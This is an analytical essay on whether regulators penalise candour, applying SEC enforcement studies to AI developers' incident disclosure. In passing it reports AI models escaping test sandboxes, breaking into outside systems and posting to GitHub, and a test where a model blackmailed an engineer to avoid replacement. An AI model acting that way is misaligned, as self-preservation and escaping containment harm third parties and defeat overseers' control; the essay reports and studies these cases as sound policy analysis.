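*SEC enforcement* (Files, 2012) tests whether the SEC goes easier on companies that are open about a restatement. The article grew out of Files's dissertation, *Do More Transparent Corporate Actions Following a Restatement Influence the SEC's Decision* (2009), which covers 1,249 restatements that companies announced between 1997 and 2005. The SEC sanctioned the company, its managers or both in 119 of these cases, about 10 percent.

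Files (2011), in *SEC Enforcement*, counted a company as cooperating if it started an independent investigation of its own misconduct, usually by outside lawyers, forensic accountants or independent directors. She measured disclosure separately, in three ways. The first was whether the company announced the restatement in the headline of its press release or lower down. The second was the type of document it filed with the SEC. The most visible type was a Form 8-K, which companies use to report important events between their regular reports. The third was the number of days from the end of the misconduct to the first public announcement.

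The effects differed by type of openness.

| What the company did | Chance of an SEC sanction | Size of the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Started an independent investigation | Higher | Lower for the company |
| Put the restatement in the headline | Higher | No detectable effect |
| Used a Form 8-K or an amended filing | Lower, but only after 2001 | Some evidence of lower fines for individuals |
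| Announced the problem sooner | Lower | Lower for the company and individuals |

In the dissertation, the SEC sanctioned 7 percent of companies that didn't investigate. Investigating multiplied the odds of a sanction by about 4.4, which would raise a 7 percent chance to about 25 percent.

Cooperation can raise a company's chance of being sanctioned while reducing its penalty, because the two depend on different decisions. The SEC has too few staff to pursue every restatement, and a case is easier to bring when the company has already hired lawyers to document its misconduct. Files suggests that cooperation may improve the SEC's chances of winning. The SEC decides the penalty later, when it has its evidence and can reward the company that supplied it.

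The condition for reporting therefore needs another term. The simple version, R ≤ p × F, assumes that a company that reports always pays R. If it pays only with probability q, it does better to report when

q × R ≤ p × F.

For a company deciding whether to investigate after a restatement, q is 25 percent and p is 7 percent, so R has to be at least 72 percent below F. The actual discount may have been a little smaller, at roughly two-thirds. The averages in Files imply that sanctioned companies that had investigated paid about $17 million each, compared with about $48 million for those that had not. These averages don't adjust for how serious each case was, and a few very large fines may have affected them heavily.

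Files tried to account for the possibility that companies investigate only their worst cases. She controlled for five measures of severity, including the fall in share price, shareholder losses and the length of the misconduct. She also repeated the analysis without the 34 of 119 sanctioned cases in which the company mentioned in its announcement that the SEC was already involved, and got the same results. But directors may order an investigation because they have seen something alarming that is not reflected in the share price or press release, and the SEC might have pursued such a case even if the company had not investigated.

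The result for speed is more encouraging. Files measured speed from the end of the misconduct, so a company could do well by finding the problem quickly as well as by announcing it quickly. If the same held for AI, a developer that searched its transcripts every week would have an advantage over one that searched them once a year. But problems that companies find quickly may also be simpler and less serious in ways that the study's controls missed.

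Managers may see these choices differently from shareholders, because an executive who helped cause a failure has little reason to order the investigation that earns the company its credit. An independent investigation reduced the company's penalty but had no detectable effect on what individuals paid. The Justice Department's policy can divide the interests of managers and shareholders even more sharply. *DOJ Issues First Resolution Under Department Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) describes how prosecutors declined to charge the French medical-device company Balt in March 2026 but also announced the indictment of two individuals.

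### What changed when the SEC could check more companies

After Enron and other accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The SEC's budget rose from $414 million in 2001 to $888 million in 2005, and it hired more than 1,000 people. The act also required the SEC to review every public company's accounts at least once every three years.

Files compared restatements before and after this change. The table shows the share that led to a sanction.

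| Restatements | 1997–2002 | 2003–2005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | About 14% | About 7% |
| With an independent investigation | 44% | 26% |
| Disclosed on a Form 8-K | 25% | 6% |
| With no SEC filing that mentioned the restatement | 2% | 12% |

In the earlier period, the most visible restatements were about 12 times as likely to bring a sanction as the least visible ones. In the later period, they were half as likely. The reversal remained after Files controlled for severity. Moving one step up the scale of visibility, for instance from an amended filing to a Form 8-K, raised the odds of a sanction by 39 percent before the change and lowered them by about 31 percent afterward. (The dissertation describes the later effect as cutting the odds in half, but its own coefficient implies the smaller figure.)

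This may be partly because in 2004 the SEC began requiring companies to disclose most restatements on a Form 8-K, so a company that didn't was breaking another rule. Restatements also became less serious on average, though that can't explain why the SEC sanctioned more of the least visible ones. Companies that investigated themselves were still more likely to be sanctioned than those that didn't.

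Despite these doubts, this is the strongest evidence in financial regulation for combining mandatory reporting with routine checks. When the SEC relied mainly on what companies chose to publicize, it more often penalized those that publicized their restatements. Once it had more staff, a duty to review every company, and a rule about how to disclose, hiding a restatement became riskier than publicizing it.

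### Credit once a case is open

Files, Martin and Rasmussen (2012) measured cooperation differently in *The Monetary Benefit of Cooperation in Regulatory Enforcement Actions for Financial Misrepresentation*. They examined 1,059 enforcement actions by the SEC and the Justice Department from 1978 to 2011 and counted a company as receiving credit only if the official documents mentioned its cooperation in explaining the penalty.

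Credit of this kind cut a company's penalty by about 35 percent, or $6 million on an average penalty of $17.3 million. If the company also ran an independent investigation and gave regulators the results, the reduction was 47 percent. Cooperation again raised the chance of charges against the company, but only from about 76 percent to 88 percent. At the average penalty, a company could expect to pay $13.1 million if it didn't cooperate and $9.9 million if it did.

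Cooperation helped companies in this study, although the earlier figures suggest that an investigation may not have. The two groups of companies were at different stages. Every case in this study's sample had already led to an enforcement action against someone, so the company was deciding how to behave in a case that would go ahead anyway. Companies in Files's restatement data had only about a one in ten chance of a sanction, so drawing attention to themselves could do them much more harm. An AI developer that has received a subpoena resembles the companies in this study. One that has just found a break-in nobody else knows about resembles them even less than the companies in Files's data did.

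Using official statements to measure credit for cooperation avoids relying on researchers' opinions about who cooperated. But regulators may praise a company's cooperation partly to justify a low penalty that they had other reasons to accept. Files and colleagues adjusted statistically for which companies regulators charged, but that can't fully establish whether cooperation lowered the penalty or officials only cited it afterward as an explanation. Other researchers they discuss studied the combined penalties for companies and individuals, and found either no effect of cooperation or an effect only before 1999.

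The later paper *Regulator-Cited Cooperation Credit and Firm Value* (Files, Martin and Rasmussen, 2019) examined 1,162 enforcement actions to see what earned companies this credit. It found that repairing the problem and self-reporting the violation explained the credit best. This pattern makes sense for a regulator that wants companies to come forward, because the regulator can reward repairs without rewarding disclosure for its own sake.

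Companies still have to guess how much the credit will reduce a penalty. In its settlement with Thor Industries, a vehicle maker, the SEC noted the company's self-reporting and cooperation and imposed a $1 million penalty (R), but it did not say what the penalty would have been without them (F).

### Distance, politics and official priorities

The SEC's treatment of companies also varies for reasons that have little to do with their behavior or candor. Kedia and Rajgopal (2011) found in *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?* that the agency was more likely to investigate companies close to its offices. They attribute this to limited resources, since nearby investigations take less time and travel.

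Kedia and Rajgopal found that companies near SEC offices were less likely to restate their accounts, as were companies in areas where the SEC had been more active, so worse behavior doesn't seem to explain the attention nearby companies received. They think these companies knew more about enforcement and took more care. But restating accounts means admitting they were wrong, so a company that fears the SEC may be slower to correct its accounts as well as less likely to falsify them. Companies near SEC offices also tend to be in large cities, where industries, auditors and press coverage may differ. Comparing companies by distance alone can't separate these explanations.

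A 2007 reorganization of the SEC provides a better test. Until April of that year, five regional offices supervised six district offices. The agency then gave the district offices regional status too. *When the SEC Watches More Closely, Do Companies Take Fewer Risks?* (2026) uses this change to study the effects of closer scrutiny. Because the companies stayed where they were while the offices changed, permanent differences between cities can't explain the result. But the financial crisis began the same year and may have affected some regions more than others.

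Koon (2026) reports in *Study: SEC reorganization, scrutiny may reduce corporate risk-taking* that closer scrutiny reduced accounting manipulation but also made companies more averse to risk. One possible reason is that managers who can no longer smooth over a bad quarter avoid projects that might produce one. Some of that caution might be welcome in AI, such as reluctance to test a dangerous model with a live internet connection, but it would be less welcome if developers also stopped running hard tests that might reveal a failure.

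Political connections also seem to matter. In *Political Connections and SEC Enforcement*, Maria Correia (2014) measured them by campaign contributions and lobbying. She found that connected companies were less likely to face SEC enforcement and paid lower penalties when they did. The effect was stronger for contributions to politicians with closer ties to the SEC, which counts against the simpler explanation that companies rich enough to donate can also afford better lawyers and accountants. If companies that expected trouble gave more, the comparison would understate the benefit of connections. But connections were not randomly assigned, so companies that build ties with the politicians who oversee the SEC may differ in other ways that help them avoid charges. The pattern also doesn't show that any official did a company a favor.

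Some uneven enforcement is official policy. In October 2026 the Justice Department told prosecutors that they "must place great weight" on factors such as whether a corporate fraud involves government programs, national security or immigration offenses, according to Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities*. Two companies that deceived their customers equally could therefore face different odds of prosecution, though the department's announcement lets companies know its priorities in advance.

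The financial studies show that a large, experienced agency can treat similar companies differently without anyone intending to punish openness. None of them can measure how much location or politics influenced California's suit against OpenAI.

### The frauds that nobody finds

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, uses the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. All of the firm's clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to distrust the old accounts, as did investors, journalists and regulators. Frauds at these companies that would normally have stayed hidden became much more likely to come out.

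The calculation compares former Andersen clients with other companies. Suppose extra scrutiny exposed fraud at 12 of every 100 former Andersen clients, and ordinary scrutiny exposed it at 4 of every 100 other companies. If both groups committed fraud equally often, ordinary scrutiny would catch at most a third of it, and the share could be lower because even suspicious new auditors miss some fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated the share at about one-third, the figure Admati and colleagues cite. They also estimated that about 10 percent of large public companies commit securities fraud in any year, with a plausible range of 7 to 14 percent.

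The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were more dishonest, some of the extra fraud found at these companies came from their behavior rather than the extra scrutiny, and normal detection catches more than a third of fraud. Even so, auditors, shareholders and a regulator with thousands of staff may miss most of the fraud at some of the most closely watched companies in the world.

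Punished companies can therefore be unrepresentative of offenders. For example, suppose 50 companies monitor their staff and 50 don't. Ten of the companies that monitor commit fraud, and the authorities catch six of them with help from the companies' own records. Twenty of the others commit fraud, but the authorities catch only three. Two-thirds of the nine punished companies monitored their staff, so someone studying only those nine might conclude that monitoring causes fraud.

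Files found a milder version of this distortion in real data. Improper accounting for revenue appeared in 53 percent of one large sample of SEC enforcement cases but in only 20 percent of a broad sample of restatements. A researcher who studied only the enforcement cases would greatly overestimate how often misstatements involve revenue. The SEC apparently found such cases more serious or easier to pursue.

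The published list of AI incidents probably has the same defect, and nobody can correct for it yet. That would take an event like Arthur Andersen's collapse, which suddenly exposed one group of developers to much greater scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their behavior. If a court or a new law required some developers, but not similar ones, to hand over all their test transcripts, researchers could compare the two groups in the same way.

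### Where the comparison breaks down

Financial regulators have several sources of information that AI regulators mostly lack. Outside auditors check a public company's accounts every year, and federal law requires companies and auditors to report certain illegal conduct to the SEC. An auditor may overlook a fraud or help hide it, as Andersen's history suggests, but regulators still have a standard set of accounts to examine. Frontier developers will face nothing similar until Illinois's audits begin in 2028.

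The SEC also pays for information. Since 2010, a whistleblower whose tip leads to more than $1 million in sanctions can collect 10 to 30 percent of the money. In a 2024 speech, an SEC enforcement official warned lawyers that keeping quiet about a violation was "a very risky gamble", citing this program and better data analysis. An enforcement official has reason to exaggerate the chance of getting caught, but a bank employee who reports a $50 million fraud could earn millions. The state AI acts offer no comparable reward to an engineer who reports a hidden break-in.

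Shareholder lawsuits provide another check on companies. In Files's data, 149 restatements led to class actions, more than the 119 that led to SEC sanctions. Plaintiffs can use these suits to force a company to hand over documents, and their lawyers profit from finding misconduct. By contrast, the people whose systems an AI model enters during a test are usually few, often unaware that it happened and unlikely to have lost enough money to attract a lawyer.

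Financial misconduct is also easier to compare across companies. Accounting rules define what counts as an error, and the fall in share price roughly shows how serious it was. Without such measures, researchers studying AI enforcement couldn't easily tell whether an authority had punished a developer for being open or for having a worse incident.

Nearly all the companies in these studies had already admitted an error or become part of an enforcement case. The studies can therefore show how announcing a restatement in a headline compares with putting it in a footnote, but not what happens to a company that never corrects its accounts. An AI developer most needs to know how disclosing a problem compares with staying silent, because silence is often legal. A silent developer may also have a lower chance of being caught (p) than a company with false accounts, because it doesn't have to get past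 an auditor every year.

Developers with publicly traded owners, such as Google and Meta, do face some of these financial checks. If one lied to investors by saying its models had never escaped a test, the SEC could investigate and shareholders could sue. But securities law generally covers only information that would matter to a reasonable investor. The break-ins Anthropic reported in July did little measurable damage, so a much larger company might be able to omit similar incidents from its financial reports without misleading shareholders.

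## Whether AI developers look less or disclose less when disclosure is costly

Regulators have used the disclosures of factories and public companies against them for decades, but frontier developers have faced that risk for only a few months. A developer worried about it can look less hard for failures, record less about the ones it finds, publish less or promise less. There is much less evidence about the first two responses, because outsiders can read what a developer publishes and promises but rarely learn how hard it looks or what it leaves out of its records.

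### Looking less and writing less down

Anthropic's conduct suggests that the risk of enforcement doesn't always stop a developer from looking for incidents. Anthropic was still finding incidents in late September, after 15 states had written to OpenAI and California had opened an investigation, and it published them. Its July search is weaker evidence, because Anthropic finished it and published the results before any attorney general is known to have acted over the Hugging Face attack.

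OpenAI also volunteered at least one failure. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the day before OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model, which had left its test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. KQED found that in late July only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and cautioned that silence from the other developers didn't mean they had none. If one of those other developers reacted to the California suit by reading fewer transcripts, the public record would look the same.

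McGregor (2026), who has spent eight years asking companies for written records, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* why the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, never attracted the corporate contributions its founder had hoped for. A person suing over an injury has to establish that harm occurred, and a company's honest written account of what went wrong could help them do so. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction while about 2,000 similar suits awaited the outcome, which gave technology companies a new reason to be careful about what they wrote down.

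According to McGregor, many companies instead collect complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws without describing any of them as harms. Engineers can still fix a fault from a bug report, but it may not explain how the fault hurt someone, which is what other developers could learn from. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't increase liability. This account is informed but doesn't count cases, so it can't show whether companies have become more guarded since July.

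Sending incident records through lawyers gives a developer only limited protection. American law generally keeps a client's confidential communications with its lawyer out of court, but not the underlying facts, so prosecutors could still demand the transcript of a break-in. A developer could avoid that only by routinely deleting transcripts before an investigation required it to preserve them.

### Publishing less

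In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page safety report, or "system card". In one test, Anthropic gave the model access to a fictional company's emails. According to the emails, a newer system was about to replace the model, and the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model frequently threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead. Headlines said Claude would scheme and blackmail, and some people on social media said the results made them distrust both the model and Anthropic. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, praised the company for publishing the test but thought the backlash would probably make other developers less forthcoming.

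In June 2025 Anthropic reported that other developers' models also resorted to blackmail in a similar scenario. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 percent of trials, the same rate as Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. Anthropic had attracted the headlines because it ran the test and published the result.

Some of Anthropic's rivals were already publishing safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report weeks later. One governance expert called the report "meager". In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. The reaction to the blackmail test can't have caused either lapse, because both came before it.

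A worse lapse followed in July, when xAI released Grok 4 without any safety documentation. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*, reports that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized xAI, and that xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, denied that the company had skipped testing for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a safety report on the model in August. Nothing public suggests that it had held the report back because of Anthropic's experience.

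Broader measures show that disclosure fell in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they make public. The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The table shows the changes at some of these companies alongside their grades for information sharing in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

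| Company | Change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025 | Information-sharing grade, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | −5 | B+ |
| Google | −6 | B− |
| OpenAI | −14 | B− |
| Meta | −29 | D+ |
| Mistral | −37 | D− |
| xAI | Not scored in 2024; 14 out of 100 in 2025 | D |

The average score fell partly because Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the index's questions for 2025 and added companies with low scores, such as xAI. But adding companies doesn't account for the large drops in Meta's and Mistral's scores, and some companies withdrew information they had once published. For instance, in 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much compute it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

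The index also covers much more than safety failures. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and how their models are used and with what effect. Lawsuits may have encouraged some of this secrecy, since a developer that lists its training data shows copyright holders what they might sue over. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. If so, the same incentive also discourages a different kind of disclosure, although the index doesn't test for this.

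Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences in index scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritize transparency, not to incentives across the industry. IBM scored 95 in the same year that xAI scored 14. That gap shows that a company can be open if it wants to be, but IBM and xAI also have different customers and different things to lose.

Neither index can show how developers reacted to enforcement in 2026. The transparency scores date from December 2025, and the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, six weeks before Hugging Face announced its breach. Both show that disclosure was already patchy before any attorney general gave developers a new reason to withhold information. Disclosure had also improved somewhat. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that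 five leading companies had answered the institute's survey for the first time.

California's complaint against OpenAI offers the most direct sign of a developer publishing less than it knows. OpenAI allegedly admitted 80 or more losses of control to the state but had made only 27 of them public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If those figures are right, the public had heard about at most about a third of the incidents. This fits the incentives of self-reporting, which favor studying failures but keeping most of them private. But OpenAI may also have considered many of the incidents trivial, or may not have finished investigating them.

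### Promising less

A developer can also reduce its legal exposure before anything goes wrong by committing to less. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it wrote. If the developer commits to having staff watch every test with internet access live, one unwatched test is a violation, whereas a prosecutor would struggle to prove that it had broken a commitment to monitor tests "as appropriate".

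OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards for models with "High" cybersecurity capability, to prevent them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model in that category. In February 2026, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released it without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the critics had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not. OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on substitute tests (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, responded that the requirement didn't look ambiguous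 to him.

OpenAI's caution and candor both helped its critics. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex* safety report says the company had no definitive evidence that the model met the "High" threshold, and OpenAI would not have triggered its own rule if it had waited for that evidence. The report also acknowledges, on page 29, that the company's measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, as Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out. A developer with a vaguer framework and a shorter report would have given the Midas Project much less basis for criticism.

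The allegation had led to no public case under SB 53 by early December, and the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) recalled the dispute in covering the Hugging Face attack. In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A developer that had never promised to publish such assessments could not face that complaint.

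Developers have been loosening their safety commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks. Of 306 commitments that changed in substance, 75 percent became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Developers also added 173 new commitments. Their own summaries of the revisions did not clearly identify 64 percent of all substantive changes, and missed weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones.

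Some of the changes are what a cautious lawyer would suggest. Google DeepMind once set a threshold at AI that made research progress substantially faster, such as twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The later version refers only to "historical rates". Without a number, it is harder for an outsider to show that the company has crossed the threshold. Google may have had a better reason for the change, such as finding that it couldn't measure a doubling.

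There is little sign that SB 53 caused the loosening. Among revisions published with an explanation, the share of weakened commitments was 78 percent before the law took effect in January 2026 and 72 percent afterward. Zhu draws no causal conclusion because there were only three such revisions before that date and five after it. AI models also did much of the classification, and no other person checked it independently.

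Competition is at least as plausible a cause of weaker safety pledges as fear of lawsuits. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally when danger approached, and that some made a pause depend on what competitors did. A company that expects rivals to keep going has a reason to drop such a pledge even if no court could enforce it. The institute also found that five developers, including those four, had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. A legal duty can therefore lead developers to publish more while leaving them free to choose promises they are unlikely to break.

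### Why some developers kept disclosing

Enforcement did not silence OpenAI or Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI disclosed the failures in its internal monitoring in early October, days after California served its subpoena. It published research on the difficulty of supervising more capable models in November, after the FTC had demanded its documents. Anthropic published its October incidents when the FTC's investigation was already public.

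This is good evidence against an immediate, general drop in disclosure, but it comes from companies under investigation, which had less to lose by publishing. An investigator with a subpoena may find a failure anyway, so a company gains little by hiding what is in records it must hand over. A company that publishes first can also choose the wording. Developers that nobody is investigating have neither reason to publish, and they are the most likely to stay silent without anyone noticing.

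Customers give some companies a reason to be open. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses were considerably more transparent than those selling to consumers, and took the top three places in the ranking. A bank buying an AI system can ask about its failures before signing a contract, which someone downloading a chatbot can't easily do. But five of the largest developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one.

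Staff can also apply pressure, sometimes on companies other than their own. Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic publicly criticized xAI over Grok 4, and Marks said that releasing it without safety documentation broke with the practice of other major developers. Researchers who care about that practice may be reluctant to join a company that ignores it. This pressure works best when a safety report is missing, because anyone can notice that, whereas outside researchers can't criticize a company over a break-in they don't know about.

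Staying silent about a problem can cost a company money under securities law years later. In March 2018, Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed private profile data. In October, The Wall Street Journal reported on an internal memo warning that disclosure would probably bring "immediate regulatory interest". Google did not disclose the flaw publicly until the day the story appeared. Shareholders sued its parent company, Alphabet. In 2021, an appeals court let part of the case proceed, finding that Alphabet could have misled investors by describing such problems as future risks when one had already happened. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

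The Google+ case is unusual because a document records the motive. Google knew about a failure, its advisers expected scrutiny, and it didn't disclose the failure for about seven months. It also kept the relevant logs for only two weeks, a policy it attributed to privacy, so it couldn't confirm which users the flaw had affected. The settlement gives listed companies a reason to disclose serious failures, but not minor break-ins that investors would ignore.

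### Why crash reports can't rank driverless-car companies

Crash reports from driverless-car companies show why the number of published incidents is a poor guide to safety. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required makers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. The agency's first data release, in June 2022, listed 130 crashes involving automated driving systems, of which Waymo had reported 62 and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, 23.

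Those totals don't show that Cruise was safer. The order doesn't require companies to report how many miles they drive, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates from the reports alone. A company with 60 crashes in 6 million miles has half the crash rate of one with 20 crashes in a million miles, but looks three times as bad in a list of totals.

Companies also differ in how they learn about crashes. The same release included 392 crashes of cars with driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human supervises, and 273 of those crashes involved Teslas. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and they could send crash data to the company automatically. Some other manufacturers depended on customers to report a crash and whether the system was on. NHTSA warns against using the figures to compare manufacturers, because a company with better data can appear to have more crashes.

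Even a mandatory report can reveal little to the public. In 2025, at Tesla's request, NHTSA withheld descriptions of the company's robotaxi crashes as confidential business information, while descriptions of Waymo's crashes were public. Readers could learn how Waymo's crashes happened and judge it more harshly than Tesla as a result.

Comparisons between AI developers have the same defects. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on what counts as a loss of control, readers could learn little from comparing their incident lists without knowing how many tests each company ran and reviewed.

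The Cruise case shows how a regulator can punish a misleading report instead of a candid one. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging.

Cruise paid three penalties for its incomplete accounts of the crash: $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement with federal prosecutors. The total, about $2.1 million, was small for a business on which General Motors spent more than $10 billion. California's Department of Motor Vehicles did far more damage by suspending Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, citing safety and misrepresentation. General Motors stopped funding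 the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Cruise would have done better to describe the dragging at once. It was likely to come out, because there was an injured pedestrian, video from the car and more than one agency asking questions. Frontier developers, by contrast, don't need a permit that a state could suspend, and the victim of a quiet break-in may not know it happened. The case supports penalties for incomplete reports, but such penalties deter a company only if someone can discover what it left out.

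### What data would reveal a chill

By early December, less than three weeks after California sued OpenAI, no developer was known to have cut back its disclosures in response. OpenAI told Boone that it would continue to share information with the attorney general. But some reactions would not have been visible by then. SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, so a developer that rewrote its framework the day after the suit could keep the new version private until mid-December. A developer that wanted to publish less about its models might not visibly do so until its next model release.

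One useful measure is incidents reported per evaluation run. Anthropic's July report implies that about 4 in every 100,000 runs had an incident. If that figure fell to 2 next year, Anthropic might have contained its models better or searched less carefully. To show which, Anthropic could publish how many runs it had reviewed and repeat its latest search on the July transcripts. If the new search missed break-ins that the old one had found, weaker searching would explain at least part of the drop.

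The time from discovery to notice would show whether developers were becoming more hesitant to disclose incidents. In July Anthropic notified the affected organizations three days after identifying the incidents and published its report three days later. It found its next group of incidents in late September and told the State Department on October 8, at least a week later. Two cases can't establish a trend, and the later incidents may have been harder to investigate. If the interval kept growing for similar incidents, lawyers might be slowing disclosure. The measure would also need an agreed starting point, because a company can make the interval look shorter by waiting to call something an incident.

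Researchers could also track the share of incidents that outsiders reveal first. Suppose developers are the first to reveal eight of the ten incidents that become public one year, and only four of eight the next. The outsiders' share has risen from 20 to 50 percent. That might mean developers are hiding more, but the share would also rise if journalists and government testers started looking harder.

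A better test would measure how many of the incidents that outsiders found independently had already been reported by the developer. If auditors find 10 incidents and the developer had reported six, it is probably reporting about 60 percent of incidents of that kind. A fall to three in 10 after a lawsuit would be worrying but not conclusive, since a developer that still reported 60 percent would have reported three or fewer about 5 percent of the time by chance. Researchers would also need figures from before the lawsuit, and the records for calculating them are mostly on the developers' own servers.

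## Rules that would make enforcement more consistent

Even before they have those records, authorities can change what a developer can expect when it discloses a failure. They could publish how much credit a developer gets for reporting its own failures, ask every developer the same questions, compare failure rates instead of totals, protect reports of near misses, and explain why they sue one company and not another. Other industries already use most of these rules, and their experience suggests where each could go wrong.

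### A published credit schedule

With a credit schedule, companies know in advance how much a penalty will shrink if they promptly report and fix a problem, how much smaller that reduction will be if they report after outsiders know, and how much concealment will add. The EPA and the Justice Department have such policies, but the state attorneys general and the FTC have published nothing similar for AI incidents. An attorney general could adopt a schedule as office policy without a new law.

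The White House has used both threats and leniency. In October the Super Intelligence Force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It has also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents (Emergent, *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*). A developer would still need to know how large the reduction is and which agencies will honor it.

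Arlen and Kraakman provide a theory for such a schedule, which they call composite liability. The penalty starts high, and a company earns reductions by monitoring, investigating and reporting. A company that does all three still pays a penalty equal to the harm from the offense divided by the chance of detection. Arlen and Kraakman keep this penalty because a company that could escape all liability by following the rules would do too much of the harmful activity. For instance, a developer that owed nothing after a well-monitored test would have little financial reason to consider whether the test was worth the danger to other people's systems.

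Suppose a developer has 10 failures a year, each causing $10 million of harm. As in the earlier example, monitoring costs $10 million a year and finds eight of the 10 failures. A failure has a 5 percent chance of becoming public if the developer never looked for it, and a 20 percent chance if the developer found it and hid it.

| What the developer did | Penalty per failure | What the amount achieves |
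| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitored, reported promptly and repaired | $12.3 million | Expected penalties for the year equal the $100 million of harm |
| Monitored, but reported only after outsiders knew | Up to $49 million | Reporting still costs less than silence if *p* has risen to 80 percent |
| Monitored, found the failure and hid it | At least $62 million | Hiding costs at least as much as reporting |
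| Didn't monitor | At least $220 million | Not looking costs at least as much as monitoring and reporting |

The penalty for not looking for failures has to be the largest because failures that nobody looked for are the least likely to come to light. A court might refuse to fine a careless developer more than three times as much as a dishonest one, and a small developer might be unable to pay. An authority that inspected monitoring directly could avoid these problems by penalizing poor monitoring before any failure was discovered.

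Denying credit for recklessness also gives reckless developers less reason to report. If a developer would owe $62 million whether it reports a reckless failure or is caught hiding it, and has a 20 percent chance of being caught, it saves about $50 million on average by staying silent. To make it report without any credit, the authority would have to charge about $310 million for a hidden reckless failure. A small credit might therefore lead developers to report more of the worst failures. The schedule should also define recklessness by specific facts, such as ignoring an alarm, because a developer that can't predict whether a court will call its conduct reckless may assume it will and not report.

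Arlen and Kraakman reject some simpler solutions. An authority could promise not to use a company's own findings against it, but they doubt companies would believe officials could ignore what they had learned. They reject legal privilege for internal audits because it can also keep evidence from being used against the individuals responsible. They also don't favor paying companies to report, because a company might encourage misconduct to collect the payment. That rules out the payment the developer in the earlier example needed when *p* was 5 percent and every report damaged its reputation.

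Arlen and Kraakman's own solution requires information that courts may not have, such as the chance that officials would have discovered a hidden failure on their own. Nobody has good estimates of this for AI. They also concluded that the federal sentencing guidelines for companies, which have used a version of composite liability since 1991, didn't create the right incentives. An authority could still publish a schedule with rough amounts and revise them as it learned how often hidden failures come out.

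### The same questions for every developer

When one developer reports a new kind of failure, an authority could ask every comparable developer to search its records for the same failure and answer under oath. After OpenAI's announcement in July, for example, the authority could have asked each developer whether any model had reached an outside system during a test. It could also have asked how many tests the developer had run, how many of those it had searched, and how.

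Section 6(b) of the FTC Act already lets the Federal Trade Commission order companies to answer written questions under oath, even if it doesn't suspect them of a violation. In September 2025 it used this power to question seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and xAI, about companion chatbots.

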